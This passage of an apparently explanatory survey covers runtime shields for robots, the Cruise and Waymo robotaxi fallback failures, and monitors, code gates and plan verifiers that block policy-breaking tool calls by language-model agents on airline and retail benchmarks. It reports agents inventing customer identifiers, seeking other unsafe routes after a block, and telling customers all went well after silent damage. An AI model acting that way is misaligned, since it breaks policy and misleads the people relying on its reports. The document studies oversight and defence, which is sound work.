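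Suppose the corridor robot is on its charger with a full battery, and its policy waits with probability 0.8 and sets out with probability 0.2. Let γ be 0.5, and let the shield rule out any action whose probability falls to 0.1 or below.

| Times the robot has waited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it sets out next | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1 |

The robot can therefore wait at most 14 times before it has to leave. This is a deadline, so it is a safety property, and it is stricter than the requirement to leave eventually. A monitor that can only stop the robot could not enforce this deadline, but the shield can because it changes which action the robot takes and has a map of which actions lead to the goal.

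The engineer can change γ while the robot is running, for example to send it urgently to a charging station when its battery is low. A smaller γ interferes less with the learned policy. Anand and colleagues prove that if the goal is achievable from every state and every state is reachable from every other, the average reward can stay as close as desired to what the agent would get without the shield, although the agent then visits its goal less often.

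They tested this trade-off in 383 randomly generated grids, running the robot for 100,000 steps in each. The robot had been trained to collect reward in one area, and the shield made it keep returning to a goal in another. As γ increased, the robot visited the goal more often but earned less reward, and the loss was greater when the two areas were far apart. For comparison, they made the robot's choices more random, so that it would eventually reach the goal by chance. For a similar reward, the shielded robot reached the goal much more often.

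In another test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A shield that enforced only safety would not have corrected this, because landing safely off the pad breaks no safety rule. The researchers used their shield to direct the lander to the pad.

The guarantee holds only if the agent starts in a state from which it can achieve its goal and the map of possible moves is correct. The shield does not need the likelihood of each outcome. But if someone blocked the corridor without updating the map, the shield would keep raising the probability of a move that no longer brought the robot closer to its customers.

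## Robotaxis and the safe stop: San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, also need a fallback when they cannot safely continue. They usually stop or pull over, and driving-automation standards call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. In San Francisco, this fallback has failed in two opposite ways. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. In December 2025, Waymo cars stood still at dark traffic signals during a power cut and blocked the streets.

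Neither company has published a formal verification of how its cars stop. The documents establish much of what happened, but outsiders can only infer which properties the engineers meant to guarantee and what they assumed.

### The minimal risk condition

California's regulations, quoted in a legal review that Cruise (2024) released, define a minimal risk condition as a low-risk state that a driverless car enters automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, describes only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

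This requirement combines liveness and safety, because the car must eventually stop and must not hit anything on the way. A stopped car also meets the passive safety standard that Mitsch and colleagues used for ground robots, since it cannot hit anything while standing still. But that standard does not cover where the car stops or whom it delays.

Cruise ranked faults in five "degraded states", each with its own response.

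| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Reduced performance that puts safe driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
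| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A more serious fault leaves the car fewer places to stop. In state 5, the car blocks its lane until a support team collects it.

### Cruise: a fallback based on a false model

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, which reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data to find out why the car behaved as it did.

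| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 miles per hour. Its software detects a collision but wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and the traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, which orders a stop |
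| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the car's software selected a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, to reduce disruption as well as danger, while in others it would stay where it was. Cruise had reason to care about disruption, because its cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

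Two errors led the car to pull over when it should have stayed still:

1. To locate the impact, the software used the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It chose to stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.
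2. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a valid stopping place.

The software's decisive error was misjudging where she was. According to Exponent, its trouble recognising her as a person did not affect this choice, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian.

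Another fallback ended the dragging. The monitoring system treated the mismatched wheel speeds as a fault in the car and never identified a person underneath. Koopman cites an estimate in the legal review that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In the car's model, nobody was underneath it, so pulling over was a permitted plan. A proof about the car's beliefs, like the proofs by Dennis and colleagues, would not have ruled out that plan. A fallback is reliable only if it is safe from every state in which it can take control, which SOTER requires of its fallbacks. Pulling over fails this condition because it is unsafe when someone is under the car, and the car's sensors could not reliably rule that out.

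Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report leaves out many technical details. Koopman, who worked from the same documents, argues that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, whereas Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. They agree about the car's second movement, and Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

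Cruise's remote staff connected to the car only when it was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to tell officials about the second movement. Cruise then recalled the collision software in 950 driving systems and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still. It estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven little more than 5 million miles, so experience on the road would probably not have revealed the problem in advance.

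### Waymo: a queue for permission

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is Waymo's own account of how its cars responded. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes first sends a request for remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

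Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the cars had handled the blackout at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening and the cars reached more dark signals.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, any queue soon clears. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to ask. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and here it depends on an assumption about how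 many cars need help at once.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised the effects after a hearing in March 2026:

- More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually.
- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

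Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes.

These figures do not show how many of the stalls came from the backlog. Waymo did not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and this may have caused some stalls because a car without a connection cannot ask for help. Waymo's account does not mention this. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, but that was an outsider's judgement two days after the event.

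During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since changed the software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain explains that, once alerted, cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals. Waymo also introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

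The software change restores progress by removing a safety check. It may also increase the risk, depending on how often remote staff used to correct a car's choice, but Waymo's account doesn't include that figure. The change also works only if the message about the outage reaches the cars.

### Why one remedy does not fit both failures

After a crash, Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a human. Waymo's cars did wait for confirmation at dark signals, but the humans could not answer in time. Koopman's advice to wait for confirmation after a crash is compatible with Waymo's decision to drop it at dark signals, because serious crashes are rare and usually happen one at a time, so a small team can respond to each. A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, which may be far too many for a team sized for an ordinary day.

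Waiting also has different effects in the two cases. A car that has just hit someone may have a person underneath it, and moving could do irreversible harm. At a dark traffic signal, one car waiting a few seconds for permission does little harm, but a thousand cars waiting many minutes can block ambulances.

If no car in a fleet ever hits anything while it is moving, the whole fleet meets that safety requirement. But a car that could make progress alone may be unable to do so in a fleet, because the cars share the roads and the remote staff. Alice, too, had blocked an intersection while each of its components worked as designed.

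Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some of Waymo's cars were blocking one another. A car stuck behind another cannot act on permission to go until the car in front moves. Remote staff who take requests in order of arrival may therefore answer many of them without freeing any car. Clearing such a jam requires a view of the whole street, which is hard to get if the system treats each car as independent.

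### Rules for stopped cars

Before 2026, California's rules left the city to do much of the work of clearing driverless cars. Conklin (2026) writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies had no duty to send help when their cars crashed or blocked a road. Conklin represents California's cities, which supported a new law.

That law, Senate Bill 1246, passed in the autumn of 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. From 2028, it also sets requirements for remote drivers and local support staff. The 30-minute limit turns "the car eventually gets out of the way" into a deadline that officials can check. The deadline is generous, since a car could obstruct a fire engine for 29 minutes without incurring this fine.

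Earlier versions of the bill dealt with the backlog more directly. The CalMatters summary lists a requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and for technicians to set out immediately after an incident. A committee analysis from the California Legislature describes a minimum of one remote worker for every three cars, or 500 people on duty for a fleet of 1,500. The law as signed may differ on these points, but the proposals show what it would take to guarantee prompt answers even when every car needs help at once.

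Other measures also cover cars that stop in the wrong place:

- Assembly Bill 1777 lets police cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations. Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, reports that it also introduces rules on emergency geofencing, in which officials mark off an area on the map for driverless cars to avoid.
- The same committee analysis lists new reporting requirements for cars that become immobilised, apparently as part of the DMV's updated regulations.
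- A bill in the US Congress would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations. ABC7 News' *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) covers its introduction in July.

Regulators have also acted against cars that failed to stop. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Fines for blocking the road give a company a reason to keep its cars moving, even at construction zones, where that can be more dangerous than stopping.

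## Language-model agents whose unsafe actions are blocked

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that look up information or change something, such as cancelling a flight booking. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software carries out the call. Developers can put a monitor between the model and this software to block any call that would break a rule, as a shield does for a robot. Blocking a call prevents the violation but leaves the customer's request unfinished. A monitor that can only block calls cannot enforce progress, so whether the agent completes the request depends on what it does next.

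### Tasks with a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The test has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

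An agent completes a task if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. In some tasks, the agent should change nothing. The tools enforce only part of the policy. For example, they reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile but accept a booking that charges for the wrong number of bags.

This score misses some violations. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct. Researchers therefore also measure the safe success rate, the share of runs in which an agent completes its task without breaking a rule:

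safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

where n is the number of runs, Rᵢ is 1 if run i completed its task and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the run and 0 otherwise.

### A checker that used the same model

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used τ-bench to measure how blocking affects safe success. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

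- Tool-Calling: the model calls tools directly, with no check.
- Triad: the model writes a plan and proposes a call. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the call for general correctness.
- Triad-Safety: this works like Triad, but the checker's instructions also include the policy's rules.

If the checker rejects a call, the agent sees the reason and tries again, up to three attempts per turn. Each model attempted all 165 tasks three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table gives the total success rate, followed by the safe success rate.

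| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, and total success hardly changed. The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

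They conclude that the checker spots violations well but that the agents cannot find a permitted alternative after a block. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, allowing more than 30 turns did not raise success, even when the limit was 80. But the design of the experiment could also explain much of the result.

### What the checker missed

The most common violation was making up an identifier. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The search worked, and the agent completed the task. The audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

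The checker's instructions, which Sah and colleagues print in an appendix, were to approve every tool that searches for data, because an agent needs such tools to identify the customer. The audit therefore counted as violations calls that the checker was instructed to approve. Because 93.7% of runs contained invented identifiers, safe success averaged over the three designs could not exceed 6.3%, however well the checker handled everything else.

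The same problem affects the study's best-known figure, that the checker intercepted up to 94% of violations. The abstract gives this as a share of actions, but the introduction and conclusion give it as a share of runs. The results show it must be a share of actions. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, Sah and colleagues list 188 interventions under Triad and 157 under Triad-Safety, out of 345 runs each, so the checker intervened in at most about 55% of runs.

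The 94% is hard to reconcile with the audit even as a share of actions. In each design, at least 280 of the 345 retail runs must have contained an invented identifier. If these were the 6% of violations that got past the checker, it would have blocked more than 4,000 others in each design. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, and over 95% of them were single rejections. The checker and the audit therefore seem to have defined violations differently.

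Enforcement was also not strict, because if the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one so that the conversation could continue. This gives up safety to preserve progress, whereas the control barrier programs for robots relax progress first. It made little difference, because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker. Counting those runs as failures lowers the success rate in just one setting, by 0.3 percentage points.

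### What happened after a block

Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that still end in success. They report that it ranged from 21% in airline tasks to near zero in retail, but these numbers come from different measures. The 21% is "policy recovery", which was 17% in retail for the same model and design. The near-zero figure is "safety recovery" in retail, which is based on three cases.

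Recovery should also be compared with how often the agents succeeded anyway. The table covers all the runs with a checker.

| What happened during the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Runs with a rejection were only slightly less successful than runs without any problems. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections, so blocking may not have caused even this small gap. These agents failed most of their tasks whether or not the checker intervened, so they are poor subjects for testing whether a block leaves an agent stuck when it would otherwise succeed.

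*Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after an action is blocked, which is a risk with any check that evaluates one call at a time. The survey also warns that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

### Gates written in ordinary code

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) replaced the model's judgement with short programs called gates. A gate receives the proposed call and the current contents of the database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

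To measure how often each gate was right, they compared the calls it blocked with each task's correct solution. A block counted as right if that solution did not include the blocked call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Times it fired | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 78% |
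| Baggage | Charging for the wrong number of bags, or removing bags | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

With the gates, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The model also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

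For the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. But the gain came from the 18 tasks where a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%, while it fell slightly on the other 32.

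Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain for gpt-4o-mini. They removed gates one at a time from a set of five, one of which they had not used in the main test. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12, while removing any other gate raised success by 3 to 6 points. This suggests that the other gates did more harm than good, but it does not establish how much the cancellation gate contributed.

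A deterministic check can be consistently wrong. The baggage gate, for example, blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues also used the same 50 tasks to write and test their gates, so the gates may do less well on new tasks.

### When blocking helps

The airline's tools will cancel a booking even if the policy forbids it, and they report no error. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without an error message. The agent has no reason to try again, and it may tell the customer that everything went well. A forbidden cancellation leads to a dead end, in the sense used for the delivery robot, because the database can no longer reach the correct state. A gate that blocks the cancellation keeps the task achievable, so here a safety rule also protects progress.

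Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes this as turning a silent failure into a clean one, from which the agent can recover. One experiment tested edits to program files that had shifted by one line since the agent read them. Edits that located their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that had to match the surrounding code exactly never corrupted a file silently. They sometimes failed to find their target, but the agent could then reread the file and retry.

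A gate also helps when a customer gives false information. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a customer makes a false claim to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate uses the booking record rather than the customer's claim. The agents solved this task in all 16 attempts with gates, but in at most 1 of 16 without them.

Gates add little when the tools already enforce the policy. Reddy and colleagues tried a set of gates on eight retail tasks, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a programming error that made one gate block corrected calls the tools would have accepted.

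Some of the benefit of blocking unsafe actions comes from the agent doing less. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into gates. They measured safe success with a separate, handwritten set of rules, because using the gates' own rules would have been circular.

| Agent and domain | Safe success, without → with gates | Database changes per run |
|---|---|---|
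| gemma-4-26B, airline | 32.4% → 47.6% | 1.41 → 0.46 |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | 41.0% → 47.8% | 1.34 → 1.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 18.4% → 46.8% | 1.65 → 0.11 |

With gates, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 117 of its 250 airline runs but made only 28 database changes, so at least 89 of its successes must have been on tasks where the right outcome was to change nothing. Changing nothing is better than making forbidden changes, but these successes are weak evidence that the agent found a permitted way to help after a block. The retail result is more informative because the agent was almost as active with gates as without them.

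However, the size of the retail gain depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer must confirm every change separately, safe success rises by 6.8 points. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, it rises by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

### When blocking strands the agent

Even when a gate correctly blocks an unsafe action, the agent can keep acting without making progress. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a gate fired repeatedly, but gpt-4o-mini never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts. This is livelock, like Alice's repeated braking and replanning. gpt-5.2 succeeded less often on three of the tasks where a gate fired.

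A badly written rule can make progress impossible for any agent. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the ones that identify customers, so the agent could never have met the condition.

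Yu and colleagues' software finds such deadlocks with a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks one of those tools until the condition holds, the software exempts the tool from the rule. This and similar checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. But the software examines each rule separately, so two rules can still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other's condition.

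Some faulty rules are structurally valid. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rule to recordings of earlier runs that had no gates. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

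An agent can also lack the permissions that its task requires. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DTap, a collection of tasks in which attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools. Their check let the agents read data but not change it. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the agents were as useful as before.

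### Helping the agent recover

Sankar and colleagues also used τ²-bench to measure the effect of including an explanation with the check's decision. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

| | No check | Block without a reason | Block with the broken rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
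| Blocked actions that the agent later carried out correctly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

When blocks came with an explanation, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered more of the blocked actions than when they came without one. Agents also completed slightly more tasks, but that difference could be chance. These recovery rates are not comparable with those in *The Verifier Tax*, because they count individual actions rather than whole runs. A low recovery rate is not necessarily bad, since an agent should never carry out some of these actions, such as changing another customer's order.

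Blocking did not raise the number of completed tasks here, probably because there was little silent damage to prevent. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database in 28 of 1,390 runs without a check.

Software can sometimes correct a blocked call itself, much as a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action. Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. For each of 252 blocked calls with a faulty argument, a program searched for a small change that would make the call acceptable. It found such a change for 88 of them and proved that the policy allowed each corrected call. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The program ran only after the conversations had ended, so its effect on success is unknown.

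*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call while the agent is running against formal rules about the order of actions and the contents of the database. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. It can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it has to request a new call from a commercial model. If the attempts run out, Agent-C substitutes a call that only reports an error, so it never lets a forbidden call through.

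### Stronger models

Kamath and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the verifier tax with stronger models, though it uses a different kind of check. The table shows the share of τ-bench tasks completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Retail, without → with Agent-C | Airline, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
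| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

Agent-C raised safe success for every model, but much less for the stronger ones, which already broke fewer rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of retail tasks and Qwen3-32B in 38%.

Kamath and colleagues also compared different kinds of check on the same agent, Qwen3-32B. In retail tasks, DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, cut safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%, while AgentSpec, which blocks calls according to written rules, raised it to 37.4%. In airline tasks, DynaGuard made almost no difference, and AgentSpec raised safe success to 38.7%, slightly higher than with Agent-C. The poor results in *The Verifier Tax* may therefore come more from using a small language model as the checker than from blocking calls.

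The agents in that study also performed poorly on the tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the airline tasks, about twice the rate of those agents. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which may break fewer rules and recover better when a check blocks an action.

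## Language-model agents whose plans are verified before they act

Checking a single tool call does not show whether the agent can still finish its task. Suppose a customer wants to switch to a later flight, and the agent cancels the old booking before it looks for seats on the new one. The airline's policy may allow both steps, but if the later flight is full, the customer has no flight. If the agent first writes out its whole plan, a verifier can find such a problem before the agent acts, provided someone has written a rule that covers it.

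*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes Soteria, a system in which a language model writes a plan and a verifier accepts it or returns it for repair. Once the plan is accepted, the same model carries it out while a monitor checks each tool call. Ankush Desai also led the work on SOTER, the framework for drones.

### Contracts, rules and plans

Soteria needs formal statements about both the tools and the policy. A tool contract states what must hold before a call and what will hold afterwards. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy rule restricts the sequence of calls. One airline rule is that before cancelling a booking, the agent must check that the customer has not already flown any part of it:

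∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: CheckFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ booking(c′) = booking(c) ∧ result(c′) = true,

where c′ ≺ c means that c′ comes before c. In words, every cancellation must follow a check on the same booking, and the check must have confirmed that no flight has flown.

A language model drafted the contracts and rules from the policy document and the tools' descriptions. A team then corrected the draft against each policy, clause by clause, which took a few hours per domain. The final sets had 24 rules for an airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a set of computer tasks.

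A plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are the stages of a procedure and whose arrows are the steps between them. Each step makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. A plan ends in an accepting state if the task is complete, or in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue, for example because the policy forbids the request. A plan can also include ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. The verifier has already checked these sub-plans and treats them like tools.

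The table shows a plan for cancelling a booking. In this simplified example, the policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only after the flown-status check.

| State | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Reads the booking | Check age |
| Check age | Calculates the hours since the customer booked | Check rules |
| Check rules | Compares the result with 24 | Cancel if it is 24 or less, otherwise Not permitted |
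| Cancel | Cancels the booking | Done |
| Done | Ends with the task complete (accepting) | – |
| Not permitted | Ends without cancelling (halting) | – |

### How the verifier rejects the plan

For each state s, Soteria calculates a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true when the agent gets there. Each tool call adds what its contract guarantees, and each guard adds its condition. Soteria then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to check three things:

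- Tool contracts: whenever the plan calls a tool, Σ(s) and the guard together imply the tool's precondition.
- Progress: Σ(s) is possible for every state before the end, and it always implies that at least one guard is true, in symbols Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
- Policy compliance: at every final state, the calls made on the way there satisfy all the rules.

The cancellation plan passes the progress check because the number of hours is always at most 24 or more than 24. If the guards were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck, and the verifier would reject the plan. Requiring Σ(s) to be possible detects branches that no run can enter and prevents vacuous proofs about states that never occur.

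The plan fails the policy check. To test the rule about flown flights, Soteria keeps a separate list for each type of call along every path. On the path to "Done", the list of cancellations has one entry and the list of flown-status checks is empty, so no earlier check matches the cancellation. Dafny reports an error, and Soteria returns the plan to the language model with the name of the broken rule. The path to "Not permitted" passes because it contains no cancellation. In the corrected plan, the agent checks the flown status straight after looking up the booking.

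### Does the progress check exclude endless loops?

Soteria also rejects any plan whose steps form a cycle, as He and colleagues explain in their appendix. Both parts of the progress check would allow a plan that kept returning from "Check age" to "Look up", because every state would be reachable and have a way out. If a plan has no cycles and the agent can always take another step until it reaches a final state, every run will reach one. The longest remaining path gets shorter with each step, like the countdowns in other liveness proofs.

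Because plans cannot contain cycles, an agent cannot, for example, plan to keep checking a full flight until a seat becomes free. The proof assumes that every tool call returns, and it covers only one plan at a time. Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer, so the conversation as a whole could still loop without finishing. Progress may also depend on the customer. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some telecom tasks in τ²-bench require steps that only the customer can carry out. He and colleagues did not test Soteria on those tasks.

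A plan can also reach a final state without doing what the customer asked. A halting state counts as a final state, so a plan that immediately refuses every request would pass all three checks. A sub-plan's own contract may rule this out, but the progress check does not.

In the mode He and colleagues tested, the plan is only a guide, and the agent may call any tool the monitor allows. If a customer also asks about a second booking, for example, the agent can look it up even though the plan does not include that step. A stricter mode permits only the steps in a fully verified plan. Even then, the language model could propose the same forbidden call repeatedly, which is livelock. In the experiments, a limit of 100 steps per task would end such a run.

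### What happens when the monitor blocks a call

The monitor is necessary because the agent may depart from the plan and verification sometimes fails. If eight repair attempts fail, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove. Before each call, the monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, and tests the relevant rules. It blocks any call that would break one of them.

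If the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking its flown status, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent also sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. Once it calculates that the customer booked 26 hours ago, for example, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. After a block, the agent can return to the planned step or take another open branch. If no branch is open, it must rely on its own reasoning, so Soteria does not guarantee recovery.

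After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's contract. If the result does not match, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof about the plan depends on the contract being accurate. Aborting is cautious, but it could leave a task half done, for example with a booking cancelled and no refund issued.

### Checking "eventually" in a run that ends

One rule for computer tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. In a run that never ends, this would be a liveness property. But these tasks end, so the agent has a deadline, and it violates the rule if it finishes without reading the file back.

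Soteria's verifier checks such rules at every final state of the plan, so it rejects a plan that writes a file and finishes without reading it. Its monitor checks them again when the agent completes the task. The monitor can then detect that a read is missing, but only the agent can perform the read.

Two of the 98 rules are of this type, one for writing files and one for editing them. The other 96 restrict a call's arguments or require something to happen before the call.

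### Results on 207 tasks

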